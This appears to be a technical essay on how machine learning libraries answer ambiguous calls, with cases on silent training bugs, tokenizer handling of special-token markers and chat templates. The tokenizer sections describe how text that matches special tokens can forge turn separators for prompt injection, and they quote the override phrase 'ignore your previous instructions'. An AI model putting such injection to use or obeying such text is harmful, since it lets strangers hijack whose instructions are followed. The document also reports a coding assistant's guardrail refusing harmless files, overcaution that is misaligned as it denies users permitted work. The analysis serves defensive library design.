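# When Machine Learning Libraries Should Raise an Error, Warn or Choose a Default

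## What an ambiguous call is and how a library can answer it

A machine learning library, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, is ready-made code that developers use to build, train and run models. A developer makes a call by naming one of the library's functions and giving it input. Most calls have one sensible meaning, but some have two, and the library's maintainers must decide in advance what will happen in those cases.

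The Python expression `'2' + 2` is one of the simplest examples of an ambiguous call. It adds text (the quotation marks make the first 2 text) to a number, so the result could be the number 4 or the text "22". Perl returns 4 and JavaScript returns "22". Python raises an error instead, and *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of its official tutorial, includes that error as an example.

Ambiguous calls in machine learning can have more serious consequences. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. A developer working with a test version of TensorFlow 2.0 wrote a call equivalent to `Adam(learning_rate=rate)`. Adam is a widely used procedure for adjusting weights, and `rate` was a variable whose value the developer changed partway through training. The call could mean that the library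 should read the value once and keep it, or that it should read the value again before each step. TensorFlow kept using the original value, 0.1. When the developer set the variable to zero, the program's only weight should have stopped changing, but it fell from 0.90 to 0.005 over ten more steps. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, took this case from TensorFlow's public issue tracker. They acknowledge that the user could be blamed, since TensorFlow has a separate tool for changing the rate. But no documentation forbade the call, and the library gave no error or warning.

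An *ambiguous call* is one that a library can carry out in two or more ways, where the input does not show which one the developer wants. By contrast, plainly invalid input, such as `1/0` or a misspelled function name, cannot work under any interpretation, so raising an error does not deprive the developer of a usable result. A bug occurs when a call has one clear meaning and the library carries it out wrongly. Whether a problem counts as a bug or an ambiguity can change, though. TensorFlow's maintainers accepted the learning-rate report as a bug, and their fix gave the call an official meaning.

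### Five possible answers

A library can respond to `Adam(learning_rate=rate)` by *raising* an exception, which is an error detected while a program is running. The program can catch the exception in a `try` statement and do something else instead. If no code catches it, execution ends with a message that shows the type of error and the line where it occurred. Raising therefore returns the decision to the developer, but a handler that catches every exception and does nothing hides the error. The Python tutorial advises developers to catch only the types they expect and let the rest through.

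A library can also *warn*, printing or logging a message and carrying on with one of the readings. According to the documentation of Python's *warnings* module, warnings are for conditions that normally don't justify ending the program, such as the use of an obsolete module, and developers can ignore them all or turn them into exceptions. Python also typically suppresses repeats from the same line of code and hides some kinds of warning by default. A warning works if somebody is looking at the screen, but there may be nobody watching a training job that runs overnight on a cluster.

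Maintainers can also resolve an ambiguous call by documenting a default. A default argument is the value a function uses when the caller leaves that argument out. In Keras, the high-level interface to TensorFlow, `Adam()` uses a learning rate of 0.001. Maintainers can settle other ambiguities the same way, for instance by stating in the manual that Adam reads the learning rate once, at the start. This gives the call one official meaning, which helps developers who read the manual. Other developers can't tell a documented default from an undocumented one until something goes wrong.

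A library can go further and guess from context, inspecting the input to infer what the developer probably meant. For example, a developer who passes a variable where a plain number would do probably intends to change it. A good guess saves time and goes unnoticed. A library makes a *silent guess* when it chooses one reading of an ambiguous call without telling the caller. A related behavior is a *silent fallback*, in which the library switches to a different method, format or setting than the one the developer requested, also without telling anyone.

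Maintainers can also design the function so that the ambiguity never arises. They might provide one argument for a fixed rate and another for a changing one, and require the caller to fill in exactly one of them. This mostly inconveniences people who were never unsure what the call meant. They have more to type, and if a later version adds the requirement, their old programs stop working.

A library can combine these answers. One that raises an error often also offers an *opt-out*, an argument or setting that lets the developer turn off the check or restore the less safe behaviour.

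### Tokenizers, checkpoints and pickle files

Much of the ambiguity peculiar to machine learning enters through the text and files that surround a model.

A language model works on numbers, so a *tokenizer* cuts text into short units called tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A few entries are reserved for special purposes, such as marking the end of a document. If a user types the characters of a reserved entry, the tokenizer can treat them as a control signal or as ordinary text.

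A *checkpoint* is a file that stores a model's trained weights, sometimes with other Python objects. To use one, a developer builds the model in code and then loads the stored weights into it. A few layers in the file may not match those in the code. The loading function can then stop with an error, or it can load the weights that fit and leave the model's other weights at their random starting values. A model loaded this second way still runs, but it performs worse.

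Many checkpoints use *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects as a stream of bytes and restoring them later. Loading a malicious pickle file can run any code its maker chose. The module's documentation warns that pickle is not secure and that users should unpickle only data they trust. A developer who uses a library to load weights may therefore be running a stranger's code, which is why PyTorch now has a restricted loader.

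### Refusing to guess, failing fast and being liberal

Programmers have argued about such choices for decades, and their advice survives mostly as slogans. *The Zen of Python* (Peters, 2004), a list of aphorisms about the language's design, includes "In the face of ambiguity, refuse the temptation to guess", which supports raising an error. It also includes "Errors should never pass silently", followed by "Unless explicitly silenced", which allows users to opt out. People quote these lines more often than "practicality beats purity", from the same list, which gives maintainers some justification for guessing when the guess is nearly always right.

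Jim Shore's *Fail Fast*, a 2004 column in the magazine IEEE Software, makes a more practical case that software should fail immediately and visibly. Many people recommend software that works around errors automatically, but Shore argues that it fails later, in mysterious ways. The developer knows where to look if the program stops at the faulty call, but if it carries on for an hour, the symptom turns up in another part of the code that has nothing wrong with it.

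Shore (2005), in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, printed a letter from Dave Kipfer, a reader who had to deal with such products at work and wasn't fully convinced. If a settings file lacks several entries, a program that fails fast stops at the first one, the user adds it, and the program stops again at the next. Kipfer wanted a compromise. A decent technical solution is to check everything before stopping and report all the problems together, and Python now has exception groups for raising several errors at once. The complaint still applies to any library whose developers raise errors without considering who has to read the messages.

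The opposing tradition comes from the internet. RFCs are the numbered memos in which internet engineers publish specifications. RFC 760, the Internet Protocol specification of 1980, told implementers to be conservative in what their programs send and liberal in what they receive, just after noting that people might interpret the specification differently. This advice became known as the *robustness principle*. RFC 1958, from 1996, went as far as advising programs to discard faulty input silently when in doubt. This approach made sense for a young network because programs by different authors had to work together before the rules were perfected, and having an imperfect protocol in use was far more valuable than waiting for a perfect one.

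*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023, RFC 9413) describes what later went wrong. It criticises the habit of quietly accepting unexpected input, including processing an ambiguous message according to what the sender probably intended, but it doesn't object to software that survives defects and attacks. If one program sends slightly malformed messages and every receiver copes, the program's developer never learns of the fault and so doesn't fix it. Anyone who writes a new receiver must then cope with the fault too, or fail to communicate, and eventually it becomes an unofficial part of the standard. Strictness also sustains itself, because anyone whose new program breaks the rules finds out at once. Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", meaning fatal errors for conditions that the specification doesn't cover, with messages that reach someone able to fix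 the cause.

Libraries can decay in the same way. Once thousands of programs depend on a sloppy call that the library happens to accept, the maintainers can't tighten the rule without breaking those programs. A strict rule causes less disruption if the maintainers adopt it early.

Still, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* leaves room for tolerance. Web pages have non-expert authors, and a flexible format makes publishing easier for them. Some software can never be updated, so returning errors to it achieves nothing. The most instructive exception is BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. Its standard required a router to reset its session with a neighbour after a single invalid update, but many implementations discarded only the affected route. In 2015 a new RFC standardised this gentler practice, with precise rules for each kind of error.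 This replaced a fatal error with a documented default rather than guesswork. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the 2023 memo, recorded "broad but not unanimous approval", because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies everywhere.

The harm done by stopping a program depends heavily on who is there when it happens, which none of the slogans mention. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the language model BLOOM-176B in 2022, which occupied 384 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) for three and a half months. If a library raised an exception on a Friday evening over a setting that makes no difference, and nobody restarted the job until Monday morning, about 60 hours, or 23,000 GPU-hours, would be lost. A developer at a keyboard would have lost ten seconds.

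### What silence costs

BLOOM also shows how long a silent fault can last. The model was too large for one GPU, so its developers split most layers across several and kept an identical copy of a few small layers on each. A bug in DeepSpeed, a library that handled the training updates, limited the size of those updates for only one of the copies, and the copies drifted apart. Nothing raised an exception, and loss and accuracy, the usual measures of training progress, looked normal. The fault ran for ten days before the developers noticed it by luck while investigating something else.

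Ten days is 240 hours, against 60 for the imaginary weekend. If only those hours mattered, stopping would save time on average when more than one alarm in four was genuine, but not if 99 in 100 were harmless. This estimate is rough, since BLOOM's developers repaired the weights and did not lose the full ten days, but it shows that the choice depends on how often the doubt matters and how long a mistake would go unnoticed.

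DeepSpeed had a *silent bug*, a fault that gives wrong results or behaviour without a crash or error message. The fault did not come from interpreting an ambiguous call. Most of the research on silence in machine learning concerns silent bugs inside the frameworks. It is good evidence of the harm silence does once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't measure how often a library misinterprets an ambiguous call.

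Tambon and colleagues' study of Keras as it was around 2020 is an early and careful example. They collected 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras from TensorFlow's issue tracker, and three of them read every report independently. They kept a case only if the bug was real, reproducible and silent, and the maintainers had fixed it. That left 77, about one in fifteen. Wrong calculations made up 30% of these, and wrong parameter settings, the group that includes the learning-rate case, made up another 21%. In their opening example, a small model classified all of its data correctly. The user saved it, loaded it straight back and tested it again, and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level for two classes. Nothing in the output pointed to the loading step. The collection can't include bugs that nobody noticed, so 77 is a minimum.

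They then surveyed developers, sending invitations to 4,187 email addresses and two Reddit forums. Only 103 people answered, so these are the opinions of people who cared enough to reply. Of them, 72.8% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that crash or hang a program. One respondent, asked about wrong parameter settings, wrote, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway." Such bugs are hard to notice because a model with something wrong in it often still learns, just less well than it should.

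Library developers can't easily test for silent bugs, mostly because a test needs some way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A crash is a clear sign of failure, but a silent bug gives no such sign. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts silent bugs into nine types and finds that eight have no check that works across the whole type. A rule that is right for one function can be wrong for a similar one. For example, swapping the inputs must not change the result of `a` times `b`, but it can change the remainder of `a` divided by `b`. The paper's tool, TransFuzz, uses language models to read old bug reports, find functions that do similar work, and write a tailored test for each. It found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, 23 of which were more than three years old. The standard method, which runs the same operation on two kinds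 of processor and compares the results, would have missed 30 of the 31.

This matters for ambiguous calls, though Zhang and colleagues don't spell out how. When a call is made, the library's own code can often detect that it has two readings. Afterwards, nobody has a general way to tell that an output is wrong, so the ambiguity may never be as easy to detect again.

Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, to catch silent errors after the call but before the model is finished. It starts with training programs that are known to work, such as official tutorials, and records which library functions they call and how the model changes. From these records it infers rules that always held and the conditions under which they apply. For BLOOM, the relevant rule is roughly that a layer copied whole onto several GPUs must have the same weights on each. TrainCheck then monitors a new training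 job and reports any rule that the job breaks.

In a test on reproductions of 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the fault first taking effect. It detected the reproduced BLOOM bug at the third step. Monitors of loss and accuracy, which most teams rely on, together caught 2 of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. With rules drawn from five or six example programs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate on working code stayed below 2%. Twenty errors is a small sample, but the gap between 18 and 2 is too wide to attribute to the choice of examples. TrainCheck also can't check inside code that PyTorch has compiled for speed.

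One of six further errors that TrainCheck exposed comes close to an ambiguous call. A user created the optimizer, the component that updates the weights, and then wrapped the model for training on several GPUs. The wrapping step replaced the model's weights with new ones, but the optimizer still held the old ones, so the model learned nothing. Each call was valid by itself, and the user got no message that the two were incompatible. TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules for this program, of which 52 reflected the real fault. That report is useful for a developer to read through, but halting the job over each broken rule would have been a nuisance, so there is a good case here for warning rather than raising an error.

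About a third of the 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied began in users' code, and another third in the frameworks. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes similar problems at industrial scale, where jobs hang or gradually go wrong with no clear sign of the cause. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a set of checks for finding problems in a PyTorch model before training starts.

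### Four questions for each case

Slogans settle little without details, so each case in the following sections answers the same questions.

- What was ambiguous? Sometimes the doubt lay in the input itself, and sometimes only in what the developer had read about the function.
- What did the library do? Its behaviour and its documentation don't always agree.
- Who found out, and when? A developer who sees an exception within a second is in a very different position from a user who notices odd output a year later.
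- What did developers do next? They may have fixed the call, switched off the check, pinned an old version or ignored the message, and a safeguard that most people switch off protects very few of them.

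## Text that matches a tokenizer's special tokens

*Special tokens* are reserved entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary. GPT-2 (2019) has only one, an end-of-text token. OpenAI put it between documents in the training data, so the model learned that the text after it is unrelated to the text before it. Chat models have more, mainly to mark where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Other special tokens have narrower uses, such as fill-in-the-middle, in which a model writes the missing part of a text from the parts on either side.

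Each special token also has a written form, usually a short name between angle brackets and vertical bars, so that developers can refer to it in code. This form is ambiguous because the tokenizer receives the same characters whether the writer means the control signal or ordinary text. A developer who keeps thousands of short stories in one file may type the end-of-text marker between them and want the tokenizer to turn it into the control signal. A tutorial about GPT-2 may contain the same marker as ordinary text because its author is explaining it.

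### The check in tiktoken

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default. Its main function, `encode`, takes a text and returns a list of token numbers. The function's documentation shows what happens to GPT-2's end-of-text marker under different settings:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| `allowed_special` contains the marker, or is `"all"` | `[50256]` |
| `disallowed_special=()` | `[27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29]` |
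| Neither argument given | `ValueError` |

The number 50256 is the control signal. The seven numbers in the second row spell out the marker in ordinary pieces: an angle bracket, a vertical bar, the words "end", "of" and "text", the bar again (hence the second 91) and a closing bracket. Both lists convert back into the same text, so a developer has to check the numbers to see how the library tokenized the marker.

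The two arguments divide the special tokens into groups. `allowed_special` holds the ones whose written form the function may convert into a control signal, and it is empty by default. `disallowed_special` holds the ones whose written form must not appear in the text at all. Its default is `"all"`, meaning every special token that the developer hasn't allowed. The function then works in three steps:

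1. It replaces the word `"all"` with the actual list of tokens.
2. It searches the text for disallowed markers and raises a `ValueError` at the first match.
3. If it finds none, it tokenizes the text, turning each allowed marker into its single number and everything else into ordinary pieces.

A marker in neither group is treated as ordinary text, which is why an empty `disallowed_special` produces the seven numbers. If a developer explicitly puts a marker in both groups, the function raises an error because it searches for disallowed markers first. Allowing one marker leaves the check in place for the rest, so the developer with the file of stories can allow the end-of-text marker and still get an error if a story contains another special token.

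OpenAI gives security as its reason. According to the documentation, somebody could use special tokens to "trick a model into doing something we don't want it to do". A chat application sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies as one sequence, with special tokens to separate them. If the text of a message can produce real separators, its author can make part of the message appear to come from somebody else, such as the developer. The author could be the user or a stranger who wrote a web page or file that the application retrieved.

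The same function is more lenient about malformed Unicode, damaged characters that sometimes turn up in text from the web. It replaces them without telling the caller. According to a comment in the code, the original text may then be unrecoverable, but "given that this is input we want to support, maybe that's okay". So tiktoken's maintainers don't raise an error for every kind of bad input. Replacing a damaged character loses only that character, whereas a false separator can change whose instructions a model follows.

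### What Hugging Face's libraries do

Hugging Face's Transformers is one of the most popular libraries for running models. By default, it converts any text that matches a special token into that token, without an error or a warning. If a developer sets `split_special_tokens` to `True`, the tokenizer breaks the matching text into ordinary tokens instead. As of version 5.8.1, released in 2026, Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* still gives the option's default as `False`.

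This default is documented, but few developers are likely to see the documentation. The page opens with a remark that most of it is useful only to people studying the library's code, and the option is listed under the tokenizer's general settings rather than in the entry for `encode`. For someone who calls `encode` on a user's message and looks at the model's reply, the default works like a silent guess.

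In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (August 2024), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compared this behaviour to SQL injection, one of the oldest security holes on the web. Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in a user's text, the database can also run any SQL in that text. The standard fix is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Karpathy argued that tokenizers have the same flaw when they look for special tokens in text that may come from an untrusted source.

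Karpathy demonstrated the problem with the Hugging Face tokenizer for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. Given a sentence with the end-of-text marker in the middle, the tokenizer converted the marker into token 128001, the actual control token. It also added a start token at the front, which causes a separate problem when a chat template adds another. Karpathy recommended turning on `split_special_tokens`, turning off `add_special_tokens`, and inserting the special tokens with separate code. For tiktoken, Karpathy recommended always calling `encode_ordinary`, which treats every marker as ordinary text and never raises this error. Karpathy wanted the conversion of text into special tokens removed from all libraries, "entirely and forever".

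Karpathy also guessed in the post that around half of existing code had bugs related to this. He had no survey to support the figure, so it shows only that an expert thought the mistake was easy to make.

Karpathy called the names of the two options a bit confusing, which seems an understatement. `add_special_tokens=False` only stops the library from inserting its own special tokens. A marker in the user's text still becomes a control signal, although the option's name suggests that the result will contain no special tokens. Transformers also has a method called `add_special_tokens`, which registers new special tokens in the vocabulary.

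The lower-level tokenizers library, which Transformers uses for most of its tokenization, has its own switch, `encode_special_tokens`. *Encode special tokens* (Arthur and Patry, 2024), change 1437 in Hugging Face's tokenizers repository, added it in January 2024. Setting it to `True` makes the tokenizer treat markers as ordinary text, but the description in the code, "Whether to use the special tokens or not", could just as easily mean the opposite. As of August 2026, the library's main reference page, Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, didn't list the switch and stated that the tokenizer never splits special tokens, so a developer who trusts the page will conclude that markers can't be treated as ordinary text.

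In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, a blog entry that borrows Karpathy's title, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) says the problem had confused him for "the best part of a year". He tried the `split_special_tokens=True` option on the tokenizer for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The tokenizer turned the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the single token 32001 by default, and into six ordinary tokens with the option. Transformers had offered this safe option since version 4.32.0, released in August 2023, but a year later Willison, who writes about language models frequently, hadn't heard of it.

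Karpathy and Willison both pointed to the `apply_chat_template` method as a possible solution for chat models. It takes a list of messages and produces tokens using the model's chat template, the rule for laying out a conversation. Willison wanted confirmation that it handles markers in the messages correctly. The documentation gives reason to doubt this, because the method inserts the messages into a text template before tokenizing the result. The tokenizer then can't distinguish the template's own markers from any that a user typed, and `split_special_tokens` would break up both. Unless the template or the application removes markers from the messages first, a user's text still seems able to produce special tokens.

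Hugging Face can't easily change the default because every program that builds a prompt as text with markers in it relies on the tokenizer converting those markers to special tokens. If the library started treating markers as ordinary text, those programs would still run, but their models would give worse answers. Thomson and Schinazi described the same problem in network protocols, where receivers accept malformed input for so long that it becomes part of the standard.

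### Errors that reached other people's users

The problem with tiktoken's error is that it can reach people who didn't call tiktoken directly. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, calls tiktoken on its users' behalf. LangChain pull request 3012, *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI*, describes a program that answered questions about a collection of documents. The program stopped with tiktoken's `ValueError` because some text contained an end-of-prompt marker.

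The error message named the marker and gave the arguments that would solve the problem. But LangChain's code called `encode`, and the class in the developer's program couldn't pass those arguments on. The contributors fixed this by adding both arguments to two LangChain classes. They kept tiktoken's defaults, so a program that sets neither argument still stops with the error.

LangChain had called `encode` only to count the tokens in a prompt and discarded the tokens themselves, so the call could not have sent a model a false control signal. Misreading a marker would only have put the count slightly off, by six tokens for GPT-2's end-of-text marker. OpenAI's maintainers can't know how a caller will use the tokens, but LangChain's developers did know, and they could have passed an empty `disallowed_special` to spare their users the decision. LangChain's 2026 reference shows the same arrangement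 in its text splitter, which cuts long documents into pieces and uses tiktoken to measure them. Users can set both `allowed_special` and `disallowed_special`, but the second still defaults to `"all"`, so one document that mentions a marker can stop the splitting job.

Users of the AI assistant from Sourcegraph, a code-search company, had fewer options. In *Disallowed special token found*, the forum user krzysztop described a project for learning about language models, whose files naturally contained the markers. The assistant refused to take those files as context. Someone replied that users couldn't change this because it was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. A later post proposed escaping the markers, the way web developers write an angle bracket as a code so that the browser displays it instead of acting on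 it.

The thread doesn't name the library that produced the message, though the wording is close to tiktoken's. If a tokenizer encodes the markers as ordinary text, the effect is the same as escaping them. The model receives the characters and can discuss them, but gets no control signal. The guardrail blocked a harmless request that the assistant could probably have answered safely.

In both cases the person who saw the error couldn't fix the call. An application can catch the exception, but tiktoken raises a plain `ValueError`, Python's general type for unsuitable values, so code that catches it may also hide unrelated faults. In May 2024 Willison opened issue 290 on tiktoken's GitHub page to ask for a dedicated exception type. This small change would let a program recognise the problem without reading the error message.

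Users of torchtune, PyTorch's library for adapting language models to new tasks, don't get to make this decision. Its tokenizer wraps tiktoken and passes an empty set for both arguments. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*, this encodes any special token as regular text and prevents tiktoken from raising errors. The wrapper looks up the number of each special token once, when a program creates the tokenizer. To prepare a chat message, it tokenizes the speaker's role and the message as ordinary text, then puts the numbers for the turn markers around them. Nothing in a message can produce a turn marker, because the wrapper never searches the message for one. Karpathy recommended this separation a few months after torchtune's first release, and torchtune still used it in version 0.4.

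Passing an empty `disallowed_special` to tiktoken removes the error but still keeps special tokens out of the result. Disabling a safety check is normally more suspect. When downstream libraries switch off the check in PyTorch's `torch.load`, for instance, they bring back the danger it was meant to prevent. A developer who copies the tiktoken setting from the error message is safer than one who uses Transformers with its default settings.

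But the message lists another remedy first, adding the marker to `allowed_special`. This also removes the error, but it lets untrusted text produce special tokens again. The message describes what each remedy does to the text without warning of this risk.

### Whether ordinary text should have been the default

Since the usual way of switching off the check gives the safe reading, `encode` could arguably use that reading by default. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, does so. *tokenizer : special token handling*, pull request 3538 in its repository, gave its tokenizing function an argument named `special`. The argument is false unless the caller sets it, so by default the function treats text that looks like a marker as ordinary text.

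OpenAI's own servers appear to do much the same. A contributor to the company's forum reported in *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?* that the servers mostly don't convert markers in a customer's input into special tokens. On babbage-002, the marker that opens a chat turn counted as six input tokens, but the end-of-text marker counted as one, so the servers did convert that marker. This is one person's testing and not a statement by OpenAI, but Karpathy also found in 2024 that ChatGPT couldn't repeat the end-of-text marker, so the company evidently handled it a little oddly.

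The best argument for raising an error is that it helps developers who write markers on purpose. Suppose a developer builds a prompt by hand, with a marker at the start of each turn, and passes it to a tokenizer that treats everything as ordinary text. The model then receives punctuation in place of turn boundaries. It will probably still answer, but less well, and the developer may blame the model. torchtune's wrapper has this weakness. According to its documentation, it assumes the text contains no special tokens, and it doesn't check. tiktoken's error catches the mistake on the first run, since every prompt contains a marker.

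In a program that accepts text from the public, the same error may not appear for months, because test messages rarely contain markers. Then the program fails in front of a user, or overnight in the middle of a large job. tiktoken's batch function, which tokenizes many texts together, returns nothing if even one of them contains a disallowed marker. A failed request is still much better than letting a stranger take over a conversation, so in this respect tiktoken's default is better than Hugging Face's. But treating the marker as ordinary text also prevents the takeover, without the failed request.

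However, it does so only for some models. Documentation from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, describes an older prompt format in which the markers around a user's instruction were ordinary text, about three tokens each. A user could type the same characters and produce exactly what the model had learned to treat as a boundary. No tokenizer setting can prevent this in a model trained that way. Mistral's later formats use control tokens that exist only as numbers, which text can't produce. Even then, reading markers as ordinary text blocks only one route for prompt injection, because a stranger can still write "ignore your previous instructions" in plain English, and models sometimes follow that instruction.

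On balance, ordinary text would have been the better default for `encode`. Most programs tokenize text that somebody else wrote, and developers who want control signals know that they want them, so they can reasonably be made to ask for them. This is a judgement about typical use. If a count of real calls showed that most people who call `encode` are assembling prompts by hand, the error would be justified. The case for Hugging Face's default is weaker under either assumption, because it saves typing for developers who write markers deliberately but leaves everyone else exposed without warning.

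tiktoken already has the function that most callers need, and it runs slightly faster than `encode`. But it has the longer name, and the error message, which is where a developer learns that the problem exists, doesn't mention it.

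## Models that ship without a chat template

A chat application normally stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and sometimes "system" for the developer's general instructions. A *chat template* turns this list into the single sequence the model takes as input. If a model comes without a template, the library could join the messages in many ways, and the messages don't show which format the model was trained on.

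### One conversation in two formats

Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the post that introduced templates to the Transformers library, has a conversation of two messages as its example. The user writes "Hi there!" and the assistant replies "Nice to meet you!" Developers of real models have formatted such conversations very differently. One format resembles the log of an instant messenger. Another, ChatML, comes from OpenAI and uses special tokens:

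| Position | Instant-messenger format | ChatML |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user's message | The word "User" and a colon | A start-of-message token, the word "user" and a line break |
| After the user's message | A line break | An end-of-message token and a line break |
| Before the reply | The word "Bot" and a colon | A start-of-message token, the word "assistant" and a line break |
| After the reply | A line break | An end-of-message token and a line break |

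A chat model is trained on conversations in one format. If a program later formats conversations differently, nothing crashes, because the model can take any sequence of tokens as input and continue it. But its answers get worse because the text is unlike its training data. Hugging Face called this a "silent error" and warned that its cause is very difficult to find.

Before templates, developers had to look up a model's chat format in its documentation, if the publisher had written it down, and reproduce it in their own code. A template is a short program, written in a language called Jinja, that the publisher saves with the tokenizer. The `apply_chat_template` method runs it. A single standard format would have been simpler, but by 2023 developers had already trained several important models on different formats.

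### The default that Transformers dropped

Transformers used to keep the chat format in the code for each model class, so models with the same architecture, such as all Llama checkpoints, got the same format. In October 2023 Hugging Face turned these formats into default templates, and `apply_chat_template` used the class's default whenever a model had no template of its own. The defaults existed only to keep old programs working. Hugging Face already described the fallback as fragile at the time, and advised publishers to set a template explicitly even where the default was right.

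Models with the same architecture can use different chat formats, so no default based on architecture could suit them all. *Chat templates*, a page in Hugging Face's current documentation, compares Mistral-7B-Instruct with Zephyr-7B. Both were made by fine-tuning the same base model, which means training it further, in this case on conversations. Mistral-7B-Instruct's format has a marker on each side of the user's message, while Zephyr-7B's has a token before every message that names the speaker.

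Hugging Face's *No more default chat templates*, the change that eventually deleted the defaults, shows that some of them were also odd. GPT-2's default left out the roles and put an end-of-text token after each message. For GPT-2 that token separates unrelated documents, so the template in effect cut each reply off from its question. Whisper, a speech recognition model, had the same default. Llama's default was more careful and raised an exception if the user's and assistant's messages didn't alternate, because Llama's chat models had generally seen only conversations that did. A tokenizer whose class had no default of its own got ChatML.

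For a while Transformers kept the fallback but printed a warning that it was "very error-prone" and that the defaults would be removed in version 4.43. The maintainers wrote in an early version of the message that "most models are not trained with a ChatML template", so they knew that this guess was usually wrong. The warning also appeared whenever code read a default template, even if it didn't use it. Hugging Face's *Refactor default chat template warnings* moved the warning into `apply_chat_template`, so that it appeared only when the library used a default to format a conversation.

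The removal came one version late, in version 4.44.0, released in 2024. Version 4.43.0 had even added default templates for another family of models, Llava, according to the change list in Hugging Face's *v4.43.0*. Hugging Face's *Release v4.44.0* listed the removal as a breaking change and said the templates "should all be on the hub", the company's site for sharing models. Since then, `apply_chat_template` has raised a `ValueError` for a model without a template, with the message "tokenizer.chat_template is not set and no template argument was passed".

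This error is better placed than tiktoken's because it depends on the model rather than the input text. A program that uses a model without a template fails on its first conversation, when the developer is probably still testing it. The main exceptions are old programs that stop working after an upgrade and applications that let users choose the model.

### How developers responded to the error

Some templates were not on the Hub. The documentation's example used Blenderbot, an early chat model from Facebook. As part of the removal, Hugging Face edited this example in several languages and deleted Blenderbot's default template, but kept Blenderbot in the example. In the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, a user of version 4.44.2 ran the example, got the error and reinstalled two packages, which didn't help. Someone replied that the defaults had "led to various issues"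 and promised to ask for a different model in the example.

In other cases, people learned something they needed to know from the error. In *ValueError*, nelab-vitro asked a model's publisher which template to use, as Hugging Face recommends. In *Cannot use apply_chat_template() because tokenizer.chat_template is not set*, CCChen tried to run a pirate chatbot on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without "Instruct" in its name. Meta gives that label to the chat versions, so CCChen had probably downloaded the base model by mistake. In *Chat Template Error*, publicmutiny noticed that the configuration file for OPT-125m, a small base model, contained no template and asked whether the model supported templates. With the old default, the last two programs would have run and produced strange replies.

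In *Cannot use apply_chat_template() because tokenizer.chat_template is not set*, a user who was training a model on conversations asked why the library couldn't infer the template from the data. The data contained the roles and messages, but not the markers to put around them. Someone who fine-tunes a base model can choose almost any markers, since the model will learn whichever format it is trained on. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a helper function that copies another model's template, adds its special tokens to the vocabulary and enlarges the new model to match. Borrowing a template is reasonable before training, but it is a guess for a finished chat model, which may have been trained on a different format.

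Transformers' error message suggests setting a template or passing one as an argument and links to a page about writing templates, but it doesn't warn that the template has to match the model's training. Hugging Face's 2023 post includes a line of code, meant for people training new models, that sets ChatML as the template. Pasting this line into a program for an existing model also removes the error, but if the model's vocabulary lacks ChatML's special tokens, the markers will reach the model as punctuation.

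Nobody seems to have counted how many developers do this. Those who do are worse off than before the removal, because the old fallback printed a warning in every run and a pasted template prints none. I would still raise an error here because a finished chat model has a correct template, its publisher knows what it is, and anyone can propose adding it to the model's page.

### Templates in serving software

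vLLM, a program that runs a model on a server for many users, also asks for an explicit template if the model has none. John6666 (2025), in *As of transformers v4.44, default chat template is no longer allowed*, answered a question about this with a link to vLLM's instructions. Those instructions help a developer supply a template, but only the model's publisher can settle which template is right.

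A server that accepts its own template can also end up with two conflicting ones. In *Why is there no effect after changing chat template file?*, a user edited the template file in the folder where Hugging Face's software stores downloaded models. vLLM doesn't pick up edits to that folder, so the output didn't change, and the user got no message saying the edit had been ignored. The user eventually wrote a separate file and passed it to vLLM with the `--chat-template` option.

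An explicitly chosen template can also be wrong. In 2026, vLLM's official guide recommended a special template for using Google's Gemma 4 with reasoning and tools. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user of vLLM 0.20.0 who had followed this advice reported that the model's reasoning disappeared during tool calls with the template and came back without it. The user had to discover the fault by looking at the output. A reply, apparently from the forum's support bot, called this a known problem with a patch, but also warned that the model's ordinary template could cause subtle bugs.

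Official templates may also have faults. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a volunteer's replacement for the templates of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 models, had reached version 22.3 in 2026. Its author says it fixes rendering errors, wasted tokens and stalled agents, among other problems. So many revisions suggest that a template for a modern model is hard to get right, since it has to format tool calls and reasoning as well as messages. `apply_chat_template` can check only that a template exists.

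### Start tokens added twice or left out

Even with the right template, a program can produce the wrong tokens. Many models expect a special start token at the front of every sequence, but the sequence gets two if both the template and the tokenizer add one. This happens when a developer calls `apply_chat_template` with `tokenize=False`, perhaps to inspect the text, and then passes the result to the tokenizer.

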